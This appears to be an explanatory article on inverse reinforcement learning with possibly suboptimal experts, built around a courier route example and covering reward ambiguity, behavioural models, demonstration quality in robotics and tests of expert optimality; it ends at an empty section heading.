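# Inverse reinforcement learning when nobody knows whether the expert is optimal

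## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each state and action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts from a record of behaviour and returns a reward function that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that economists have a related idea in revealed preference. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications such as a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a human operator, and the prediction of taxi routes.

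The term "expert" can mislead because it refers to whoever produced the observed behaviour, whatever their skill. An optimal expert is one who could not have done better. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the expert's actions in them. Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires an assumption about how good the expert is, usually that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe this assumption as "optimal, or at least good, behavior".

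### States, policies and returns

Most of the theory describes the expert's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, the chance of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the chance of each action in every state. If a run through the task visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and takes actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, its return is

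$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and $J(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy. There is a handy way to split this up. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and action; multiply each entry by its reward, add up, and the result is $J(\pi)$. Behaviour sits in one factor and reward in the other.

IRL relies on three more quantities. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return a policy can expect from state $s$ onward. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much the agent would gain by departing from the policy once to take that action. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines a policy as optimal if no action has a positive advantage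 over it in any state. This is slightly stricter than requiring the highest average return, because a policy can earn that and still choose badly in states it never reaches.

For example, a courier can take a parcel across a city by two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes, and route B takes 14 and passes a park. The courier's reward is minus the number of minutes, plus some amount $v$ if the route passes the park, so A is worth $-10$ and B is worth $-14 + v$. An observer knows everything here except $v$. The courier takes B.

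### The problem Ng and Russell posed

IRL got its formal statement from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, who set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The input is an MDP with the reward removed, together with the expert's policy $\pi^E$ or, more realistically, a finite set of trajectories. The task is to find a reward function that makes $\pi^E$ optimal, which in terms of advantages means

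$$A^{\pi^E}(s,a) \le 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Ng and Russell worked with rewards that depend only on the state, and there the condition has a neat matrix form, which Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Label the actions so that the expert takes $a_1$ in every state, and let $P_a$ be the table of transition chances under action $a$. If the expert keeps acting as before, the long-run values of the states are $V^{\pi^E} = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

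$$P_{a_1} V^{\pi^E} \ge P_a V^{\pi^E} \quad \text{in every state}.$$

On the left is the average value of the next state after $a_1$, and on the right is the average after $a$. The reward of the current state drops out because the expert collects it either way. The resulting inequalities are linear in $R$, so a linear program can efficiently search for rewards that satisfy them.

The courier would gain $-10 - (-14 + v) = 4 - v$ by switching from B to A. If the courier is optimal, this gain cannot be positive, so $v$ is at least 4.

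The courier's choice of road implies that passing a park is worth at least four minutes of the courier's time only if that choice was optimal. Sometimes this assumption fails visibly. Suppose there is also a route C that takes 20 minutes and passes no park, and the courier takes it. If minutes can only count against a route and parks only in its favour, C is optimal only when both have a weight of zero. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same problem in apprenticeship learning, an early IRL method, where the optimisation may return a weight of zero on every feature if the expert is suboptimal. Zero weights at least warn the user that something is wrong, but a mistaken choice of route B would give no such warning, because a sensible reward explains it.

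Ng and Russell saw the difficulty. According to Alexander's account, they named suboptimality in the agent's actions as an important problem for later research.

### What stays ambiguous even with an optimal expert

Even if the courier is optimal, the reward is still highly ambiguous. It helps to keep this ordinary ambiguity separate from the problems that arise when we doubt the courier's skill.

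The crudest case is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The same is true of any constant reward in a task of fixed or endless length. The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. The courier example avoids both problems only because it sets the reward for each minute to $-1$ in advance, using knowledge that did not come from the demonstrations.

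Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ that attaches a number to each state, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, each step subtracts what the previous step added, so in an endless task only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the courier's case (without discounting), one could add 6 points for entering the park and subtract 6 for leaving it. The reward for entering the park therefore does not show by itself whether the courier likes parks.

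Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its average the same. An optimal expert reveals only the top of this ranking, so its behavior is consistent with even more rewards. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that scale and shaping never change the optimal policy, so a user can ignore them, but that other differences between candidate rewards do change it, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visits.

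One response is to stop picking a single reward and keep them all. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour and the stated assumption about its quality. For an optimal expert in a task with a fixed number of steps, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an explicit recipe, which Metelli and colleagues restate. A reward is feasible if and only if, at each step $h$, it has the form

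$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - C_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi^E_h(a \mid s) = 0],$$

where $V_h$ is any function of the state (zero after the last step) and $C_h$ is any function that is never negative. So one builds a feasible reward by choosing whatever values one likes for the states, which is the shaping part, and then choosing a penalty of any size, zero included, for each action the expert never takes. For the courier, with the minute fixed at $-1$, the free penalty on route A is $v - 4$. It can be 0 or 4,000. Optimal behaviour puts a floor under $v$ and no ceiling over it.

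The definition extends to experts who fall short. The suboptimality gap of an expert under a reward $R$ is the best achievable return minus the return that the expert's policy earns:

$$\text{gap}_R(\pi^E) = \max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi^E).$$

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set for an expert whose gap lies in a known range $[L, U]$ as all rewards that put the gap in that range. Setting $L = U = 0$ gives the optimal case. The courier who takes B has a gap of $4 - v$ if $v$ is below 4 and zero otherwise. If the observer allows a gap of up to $\varepsilon$ minutes, the conclusion about the park weakens from $v \ge 4$ to $v \ge 4 - \varepsilon$.

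### Three standard models of behaviour

An IRL method assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and inverts that rule to infer a reward function from the expert's behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

Under **optimality**, the rule already described, the expert only takes actions that maximise $Q^\star(s,a)$, the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. If the expert takes several actions in the same state, they must all tie for best, so how often it picks each one carries no information about the reward.

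**Boltzmann rationality** makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a')\big)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. When $\beta$ is near zero, the expert chooses almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the behaviour approaches optimality. Every action has a nonzero probability, so no single mistake can rule out the true reward.

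**Maximum causal entropy** changes the expert's objective. The expert maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the action choice, a measure of how spread out it is, and $\alpha > 0$ sets how much randomness is worth. The solution looks a lot like the Boltzmann rule: action probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q^S_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$, where the "soft" value satisfies

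$$Q^S_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^S_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right].$$

The two models differ in how they treat the expert's future actions. In the Boltzmann formula, the expert may make a mistake now, but the value of each action is calculated as if the expert will act optimally from the next step on. The soft value also accounts for randomness in later actions. Skalse and Abate compare two train journeys, one direct and one with several connections that is slightly faster if the traveller makes them all. An optimal traveller may take the connections, but a traveller with limited abilities may well prefer the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures that caution.

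Maximum entropy IRL methods assume this kind of noisy optimality, and they are popular largely because they handle imperfect data. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so any set of demonstrations has some probability under the model. They also warn that the causal version matters when outcomes are uncertain, because maximising the plain entropy of whole trajectories biases the method towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

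The choice between models changes the answer. Say the courier takes route B on 80 days out of 100. Under optimality both routes must tie, since the courier uses both, and $v$ is exactly 4. Under Boltzmann rationality the odds of B over A are $\exp(\beta(v-4))$, which gives

$$v = 4 + \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ per minute that comes to about 5.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to about 17.9. (Maximum causal entropy gives the same figures with $\alpha = 1/\beta$, because a single decision has no later steps on which the two models could differ.) If the courier takes B on only 20 days, assuming optimality still gives 4, but the Boltzmann model gives 2.6 with $\beta = 1$ and $-9.9$ with $\beta = 0.1$. The negative value implies that the courier would take a long detour to avoid a park. Lazzati and colleagues point out that methods that start from different assumptions about the same expert's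 policy are trying to estimate different reward functions. More data will not make their estimates agree.

Each of the three models assumes either that the expert makes no mistakes or that the mistakes are scattered randomly around sensible choices. None can represent an expert who makes the same mistake every day for the same reason. Skalse and Abate call the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour "incredibly complex", and they cite observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Such a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the behaviour is called misspecification.

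### Copying the expert, or finding out what the expert wants

The courier may mistakenly believe that route A takes 17 minutes, perhaps because of roadworks that ended last spring. The courier then compares $-17$ with $-14 + v$ and chooses B whenever $v$ is above $-3$, so the courier may place no value on the park or even mildly dislike it. An observer can't distinguish this courier from one who has accurate information and likes the park, because both take B every morning. Observing a hundred such mornings makes the problem worse under the Boltzmann model, where the likelihood of an unbroken run of B keeps rising with $v$, so the fit improves as the estimate moves further above zero.

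How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. IRL has had two purposes from the start, and Ng and Russell mention both: acquiring skilled behaviour and working out what reward a natural system is optimising.

When the goal is imitation, the user wants a machine that performs the task about as well as the expert. Skalse and Abate say it is then not fundamentally important whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. A delivery robot that copies the courier takes B and arrives in 14 minutes. If the courier was mistaken, the robot wastes the same four minutes the courier did. Under certain conditions, a machine that matches the expert closely enough is guaranteed to earn nearly the expert's return, whatever the true reward is.

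A user who hopes to improve on the expert, or to use the reward in a new place, relies more on this assumption. Arora and Doshi give the usual argument for transferring the reward, which is that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward should still apply. In a driving example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot that only copies an expert's turns has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route. This works if the expert does prefer those roads. A planner given $v = 4$ and used in another city will take detours of up to four minutes for every park it can find, even though the courier may never have cared about parks.

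When the aim is to find out what the expert wants, the estimate of $v$ is the final result, so nothing else can make up for an error in it. If an assistant concludes that the mistaken courier loves parks, it will suggest greener routes, but the courier needed to be told that route A takes 10 minutes. Not knowing the expert's level of skill therefore does more harm here than in imitation, where the expert's own performance limits the loss.

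### The circle

Checking whether an expert is optimal requires a reward, so the check cannot come before inferring the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines the suboptimality gap as a function of both a reward and a behaviour. The courier on route B is optimal if $v$ is 5 but wastes four minutes a day if $v$ is 0. Under a constant reward, which Kim and colleagues single out as a degenerate solution, all behaviours are equally good, so every expert counts as optimal.

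Inferring the reward requires a judgement about the expert, which itself requires knowing the reward. Measuring the success of an IRL method raises the same problem. Arora and Doshi recommend scoring a method by the value lost when the learned policy replaces the expert's, but they note that this calculation uses the true reward, so it only works on test problems where the reward is already known.

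In the courier's case the circle is a single inequality, $v \ge 4 - \varepsilon$, with two unknowns. Observing more route choices would not determine either one, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a no-free-lunch theorem showing that this problem is general. Asking the courier how long route A takes would help a good deal. An answer of 10 minutes would leave the case for the park much as it was, but an answer of 17 would reduce the lower bound on $v$ from 4 to $-3$.

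## Why optimal demonstrations are hard to collect

People who demonstrate tasks for a robot often cannot get the machine to do what they intend. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Cao (2022) attributes the shortage of optimal demonstrations partly to this difficulty and partly to people's limited rationality. A robot may also be unable to follow a flawless demonstration given on a robot with a different body. Cao gives the example of a three-joint arm, which moves in a single plane, and a seven-joint arm, which can move anywhere in the space around it. The three-joint arm may be unable to reproduce what the seven-joint arm does.

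### Control, planning and cost

In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) measured how bad the control problem can get. Operators steered a two-armed robot with virtual-reality controllers and made ten attempts at each of three tasks. They failed every time to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes to a raised surface, and on average 0.3 tomatoes were still on the plate at the end. One cause was that small discrepancies between the two handheld controllers left one arm higher than the other, which tilted the plate. The operators succeeded once at passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and never at pouring wine into a glass in a robot hand with 15 joints.

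Software can help operators give better demonstrations. A coding agent wrote "guardrails", a program that sits between the operator and the robot and alters commands that are likely to end in failure, for example by keeping the two grippers level. After two rounds of revision, operators succeeded in seven, nine and nine attempts out of ten, compared with two, six and six when the rules were written by human specialists. However, the training data contain the altered command, which is the one the robot carries out. This is harmless for imitation, but inferring a reward from it would wrongly attribute to the operator a concern for level plates that came partly from the guardrails. For IRL, the record therefore also needs the operator's original command, which Song and colleagues kept in their logs.

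Other experts can't work out what the best behaviour would be. Lazzati and colleagues give this as a general reason to expect humans to be suboptimal, and helicopter aerobatics provides an example. In a manoeuvre called a tic-toc, the helicopter rocks rapidly back and forth on the spot with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, tried to write out a path for it by hand. The attempts failed repeatedly, even though a computer did the flying and human reflexes played no part, because pitch, thrust and movement in both directions depend on each other in ways that are very hard to plan for.

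Danger and expense mostly limit the number of demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues mention damaged helicopters and injured road users as risks of letting a learning algorithm experiment. An algorithm that may not experiment has to learn from a fixed batch of recordings. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the source of the robomimic datasets, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of a smaller batch depends on the task. Simulated robots trained on a fifth of the demonstrations still lifted a cube or moved a can in 75 to 100% of trials. On harder tasks, halving the data substantially reduced performance. Harder tasks also take longer to demonstrate. Proficient operators needed about 48 time steps to lift the cube, and 469 to have two arms fetch a hammer, hand it over and put it in a bin.

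### Operators of mixed skill

Robomimic also measured what an operator's skill does to the robot that learns from it. Six people steered simulated arms with their smartphones while they watched a video stream in a web browser, some of them thousands of miles from the server. Mandlekar and colleagues graded them by experience into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators, each of whom gave 50 demonstrations per task. (The two-armed hammer task worked differently, with operators in pairs.) A separate dataset holds 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator. These are the results for picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod:

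| Source of demonstrations | Number | Average length (steps) | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient operator | 200 | 151 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Two "better" operators | 100 | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two "okay" operators | 100 | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two "worse" operators | 100 | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| All six operators | 300 | 269 | 52.7% | 78.0% |

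Both methods are imitation learning, not IRL. Plain cloning trains a network to output the operator's action for the current state, and the other version also uses recent states.

The demonstrators' skill clearly matters, since the same number of demonstrations is far more useful from the better pair than from the worse pair. Whether weak demonstrations do harm is less clear. In the study, adding the worse pair's 100 demonstrations to the better pair's 100 lowered plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. The quality of a set of demonstrations therefore depends partly on the method that learns from it.

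Mandlekar and colleagues treat the length of a demonstration as a proxy for its quality, and the table shows that length tracks experience closely. This proxy is sensible for getting a nut onto a rod, but it assumes that time is what counts, which is already a guess about the reward. By the same measure, the courier's route B is a worse demonstration than route A because it takes longer, even if the courier prefers it for its parks.

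Five years later, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings in *CuraEval* to test whether a computer can pick out the good demonstrations. They scored the 300 demonstrations of each task by length, smoothness, diversity and estimated influence on the trained robot. They then kept the best-scoring quarter, half or three quarters and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size and from the full set. On the nut task, keeping the shortest half gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. The best selection reached 82.4%, but the 95% interval for its advantage over the full set ran from about −1 to +6 points. After correction for the number of comparisons, no selection method significantly beat using all the data, though a modest gain remains possible.

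In the smallest selections tested, the 75 shortest demonstrations included 60 from the higher-skill operators and only three from the lower-skill ones. Robots that learned from them succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for robots that learned from a random 75. Xu and colleagues warn that picking smooth or efficient demonstrations can remove useful examples of what to do in messier situations.

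Some quality scores also measure something simpler than their names suggest. One score, which sums the power spectrum of the gripper's positions, ranks demonstrations almost exactly as length does (a correlation of 0.999 on the nut task), and Xu and colleagues proved that shuffling the positions would not change it. Results can also depend on how the robots are evaluated. Keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations at first seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When the team tested only the final version of each robot, with more trials and a different random seed, success was slightly lower with this filtering (79.5%) than without it (80.5%). Robomimic's original figures also report each robot's best result during training, so the large gaps in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

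Even successful demonstrations can train a robot poorly if they are inconsistent. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) tested this with scripted, simulated demonstrations of grasping, all of them successful. Robots trained on demonstrations with similar paths, grip angles and timing succeeded in 87.5% of trials. Varying only the path cut this to 10%, and varying only the grip angle or only the timing cut it to 2.5%. The study then had 20 novices practise giving demonstrations, half of them with an augmented-reality headset that displayed a corridor to stay inside, a good place to grip and a speed limit. The other half practised just as much without guidance. When the trained group later demonstrated lifting a block without the guidance, robots that learned from them succeeded 75% of the time, up from 14% before training. The control group went from 17% to 15%. Two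 months later, the trained group still had a clear lead on new tasks.

This result is useful for building robots that work, but it gives little evidence about whether the demonstrators were optimal. Training mostly made the novices more consistent, and a person can make the same mistake consistently. Experts set the corridor and the speed limit, so the novices also learned the experts' idea of a good movement. IRL applied to the novices' demonstrations might well recover the experts' preferences instead of the novices' own.

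Language-model training also relies on people of mixed skill, and their work is harder to check. Kim and colleagues point out that the supervision commonly comes from many imperfect human raters, who differ from one another, rather than from one optimal expert. Whether a nut is on the rod can be checked directly, but checking whether a rater picked the better of two essays usually requires asking another rater. There may not even be a single grade that describes each person's skill. Kim and colleagues mention demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks, in which case they have no overall ranking.

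### Estimating the intended flight

In helicopter aerobatics, even an expert cannot provide an ideal demonstration. Coates and colleagues had an expert pilot fly a remote-controlled helicopter through each manoeuvre several times. The flights were "suboptimal in different ways", so the researchers tried to estimate the single path that the pilot had been aiming for.

Averaging the flights moment by moment would not work. The pilot flies faster on some attempts than on others, so the tenth second of one flight may match the eleventh of another, and the average of several flyable paths may be a path that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues instead wrote down a model of how an intended path turns into a recorded flight:

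$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \omega^k_j.$$

Here $y^k_j$ is the helicopter's state and the pilot's control input at moment $j$ of flight $k$, and $z$ is the hidden intended path. The index $\tau^k_j$ gives the point on the intended path that the pilot had reached at that moment. The term $\delta^k_j$ is a slow drift in position, and $\omega^k_j$ is random error, which covers both sensor noise and the pilot's slips. A second equation keeps the intended path flyable:

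$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ is a crude model of helicopter flight and $\beta_t$ corrects it wherever all the flights depart from it in the same way. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates the model's noise levels and the most likely intended path for the current alignment of the flights, and then it realigns each flight with that path.

The method depends on the pilot's errors differing between flights. The model treats the random errors as independent, even though Coates and colleagues knew that errors within a flight are related, and the drift term is there to absorb the worst of this. Why independence matters is easiest to see in a stripped-down version with one quantity, such as the height at the bottom of a loop. Suppose flight $k$ records $y^k = z + b + e^k$, where $e^k$ is an error that changes from flight to flight and $b$ is one that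 the pilot makes every time. The average over $M$ flights is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} y^k = z + b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^k.$$

If the errors that vary between flights are typically 3 metres, combining nine flights reduces their contribution to about 1 metre. But if the pilot also comes out of every loop 2 metres low, that error will remain even after a thousand flights, and the estimated plan will include it.

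Coates and colleagues partly remedied this by adding knowledge that the pilot had but could not demonstrate. A good flip stays in one place, so they specified that the intended position was fixed, within a small error. They similarly specified which parts of an airshow should lie in a single plane. This information can correct an error shared by all the flights because it does not come from them.

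The computer flew the tic-toc on its first attempt, and flew it better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. During rolls in place, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 for the best earlier automatic system. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later got a helicopter to perform a manoeuvre called chaos, often considered the hardest in aerobatics, after the expert had demonstrated only flips in place.

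Still, the method recovers a path, and the researchers wrote the controller's reward themselves, mainly to penalize straying from that path. The method can improve on a pilot who intends the right maneuver but flies it imperfectly. It wouldn't help with the courier, who takes route B every morning on purpose.

### Drivers who would not want to be their own passengers

Suppose the expert makes only negligible errors of execution. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car to copy how they drive. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulator replayed four stretches of driving in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The students didn't know that their own driving was included, and the researchers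 changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it. The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four stretches, but the other six never did. A score for defensiveness, built from measures such as the distance to the car ahead, gives stronger evidence. On average, people preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they had ($p = 0.012$). When the stretches were analysed separately, the difference was significant on only two, and on one stretch the average preference leaned towards more aggressive driving.

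The driving style people thought was their own predicted their preference much better than their actual style did. Depending on the stretch, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was their own, but 46 to 67% misidentified their own style. One participant objected that the car left "a lot of room, more than I would have" during what was actually the participant's own lane change.

The sample was small, the simulator did not move, and participants could only choose the best of four styles, so the study doesn't establish how people want to be driven. It does show why even skilled drivers may not demonstrate the driving they want from a car. IRL applied to the first session could find a reward that explains each student's driving very well, but a car that maximised that reward would often be more aggressive than the student would like.

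The gap has at least two possible explanations. The students may drive less carefully than they would like, which would make them suboptimal experts. Or they may want different things as drivers and as passengers, in which case each is optimal for a reward that isn't useful to the car's designer. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control, which supports the second explanation. Their own experiment cannot separate the two because it changed the students' role and asked them for a judgement at the same time.

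### Experts that are machines

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that when no human expert is available, the expert is typically an algorithm, often one that is slow and tailored to specific instances of a problem. A network that imitates it can be much faster and handle larger instances.

A route planner could do the courier's job and compare every route without error, but it needs a value for $v$ first. If someone enters 5, it takes B, and an observer who applies IRL to its choices will correctly conclude that the entered value is at least 4. Machine experts are therefore useful for testing IRL methods, since the right answer is known, but observing them can't show what anyone wants beyond what somebody has already written down.

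Trained agents may not be near-optimal either. Mandlekar and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to produce machine demonstrations for robomimic. They used a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, but the agents learned only the two easiest tasks, the cube and the can. The can took 7.2 million training steps, and the best agents reached success rates of about 70 to 80%. The published recordings contain a different reward, which only marks whether the task was completed. Anyone testing IRL on such data should therefore check which reward the agent was trained on, because it may differ from the one in the file.

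### What to record while collecting

Most of the information that would help to judge an expert is easy to record during collection and hard to reconstruct later. The first thing to record is who gave each demonstration. Xu and colleagues could discover that the shortest demonstrations came almost entirely from skilled operators only because the robomimic data identified the operator for each one. A name or number for each person is enough, along with their experience, the device they used and any training or software assistance they had. Given the driving study, it is also worth recording whether the demonstrator will be the one who lives with the result.

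Repeated attempts at the same task, preferably from the same starting point, show how much a person's errors vary, which is what the helicopter method needed. They cannot reveal an error that the person makes every time. Attempts by other people are more likely to reveal it, as long as those people did not all learn the task from the same instructor. Failed attempts are also worth keeping. Song and colleagues found that robots working under guardrails did somewhat better on all three tasks when they had also learned from imperfect attempts, but this is only suggestive because each figure came from ten trials and the training set was larger.

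Any available outside score, such as success, time taken or damage done, should be recorded in its raw form, and more than one score is better. In the tomato task, operators using the first version of the guardrails succeeded in six attempts out of ten and kept an average of 7.4 tomatoes on the plate. With the final version they succeeded in seven and kept 6.7. Which version gave the better demonstrations depends on how much a tomato matters, but a record of only success or failure would favor the final version without showing that it kept fewer tomatoes. Even with a score, a method may fail to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. For one robomimic dataset, an operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once placing the can correctly and once deliberately throwing it away. The methods that learned from the success labels mostly struggled to tell the two apart, and the best reached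 75.3%, whereas cloning with memory does nearly perfectly on 100 good demonstrations alone.

Finally, the record should include what the expert could see and what they believed about the task. Robomimic's operators judged distances from a video stream, while many of the robots trained on their data received the exact position of every object. A hesitant grasp that looks like poor skill in the robot's data may have been a sensible response to a bad camera angle. The courier's record would need only one more column, for the travel time the courier expected on each route that morning.

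## Testing whether the expert is optimal

Before trusting a reward learned from demonstrations, an observer would like to know whether the expert was good. In a single environment, with any reward allowed, the observer cannot find this out by checking whether some reward makes the expert's behaviour optimal, because such a reward always exists.

The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it always passes. Banning it, along with every other constant reward, doesn't help, because the observer can still choose

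$$R(s,a) = -\mathbf{1}[\pi^E(a \mid s) = 0],$$

which takes away a point for any action the expert never takes in that state. The expert never loses a point, and nobody can do better than that. (In the recipe for feasible rewards, this is the case where every state value is 0 and every penalty is 1, so the feasible reward set is never empty.) A courier who takes route C, which lasts 20 minutes and passes no park, is optimal under a reward that penalises every other route. An IRL program that returns a reward has therefore tested nothing, since some reward fits any behaviour at all.

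### Limiting the rewards

A test needs some behaviour that no permitted reward can explain. The usual way to get one is to allow only weighted sums of a few features, such as minutes and parks. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a result of Ng and Russell for this case. Let $\mu^{(s,a)}$ be the discounted amount of each feature that the expert can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on as usual. If the expert takes $a$ when $b$ was available, the weights $w$ must satisfy

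$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0.$$

Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the weights that make the expert optimal lie where all the halves overlap. How much a demonstration narrows the weights depends on where it starts. In a six-cell grid from Brown and Niekum, one demonstration does not show whether grey cells are worse than white ones. Another starts in the top right corner, where the expert must detour around the grey cell, and it narrows the weights as much as seeing the whole policy would.

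Each of these cuts passes through the point where all weights are zero, so none of them rules out the zero reward. Fixing the weight of a minute at $-1$ does. The courier on route C now fails the test whatever a park is worth, because route A is 10 minutes shorter. A courier on route B passes if $v \ge 4$, and one on route A passes if $v \le 4$. With one set of travel times, the test therefore detects only choices that are suboptimal for every value of $v$.

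### The courier in changing traffic

Suppose that on market days traffic slows route B from 14 minutes to 20, while route A still takes 10. The courier knows this, and the value of the park stays the same. There are four possible patterns of behaviour:

| Choice when B takes 14 minutes | Choice when B takes 20 minutes | Values of $v$ that fit |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | 10 or more |
| B | A | 4 to 10 |
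| A | A | 4 or less |
| A | B | none |

The courier who takes B at 14 minutes and A at 20 passes, and the second observation also sets an upper bound on $v$. The courier who takes A at 14 and B at 20 fails, because $v$ would have to be both at most 4 and at least 10.

A failed test also gives a rough measure of how bad the choices were. If the observer lets each choice fall short of optimal by up to $\varepsilon$ minutes, the conditions become $v \le 4 + \varepsilon$ and $v \ge 10 - \varepsilon$, which can both hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 3. So whatever the park is worth, this courier loses at least three minutes' worth of value on one of the two kinds of day.

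Even this failure depends on the assumption that minutes count against a route. If route C were closed, a courier who enjoys every minute on the road and dislikes parks (plus 1 per minute, minus 7 for the park) would be rational to take A at 14 minutes and B at 20. Most observers will rule that courier out, but they need knowledge from outside the demonstrations to do so.

A test with only two environments is also easy to pass. A courier who flips a coin each time passes three times out of four. If the observer sees one choice at each of ten different travel times for route B, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns pass, so the same courier would pass about 1% of the time.

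Passing the test is much weaker evidence when the courier is systematically wrong. Suppose the courier who believes that route A takes 17 minutes places no value on the park. This courier chooses B when it takes 14 minutes and A when B takes 20, and so passes the test. The observer then confidently concludes that the park is worth between 4 and 10 minutes to the courier, although its true value is 0. Testing more travel times for route B will not expose the mistake. If B takes $t$ minutes, the mistaken courier chooses it when $v > t - 17$ and an informed courier when $v > t - 10$, so the mistaken courier behaves exactly like an informed one who values the park seven minutes more.

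A different kind of change would expose the mistake. Suppose the city closes route A for a week and signposts a 12-minute diversion with no park. The courier, who knows how long the diversion takes and doesn't care about parks, takes it instead of the 14-minute route B. That choice requires $v \le 2$, which contradicts the earlier $v \ge 4$. The closure exposes the mistake because it removes the one route the courier is wrong about. An observer who suspects a particular mistake should look for environments where it no longer affects the expert's choices, or affects them by a different amount.

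### The same test for shoppers

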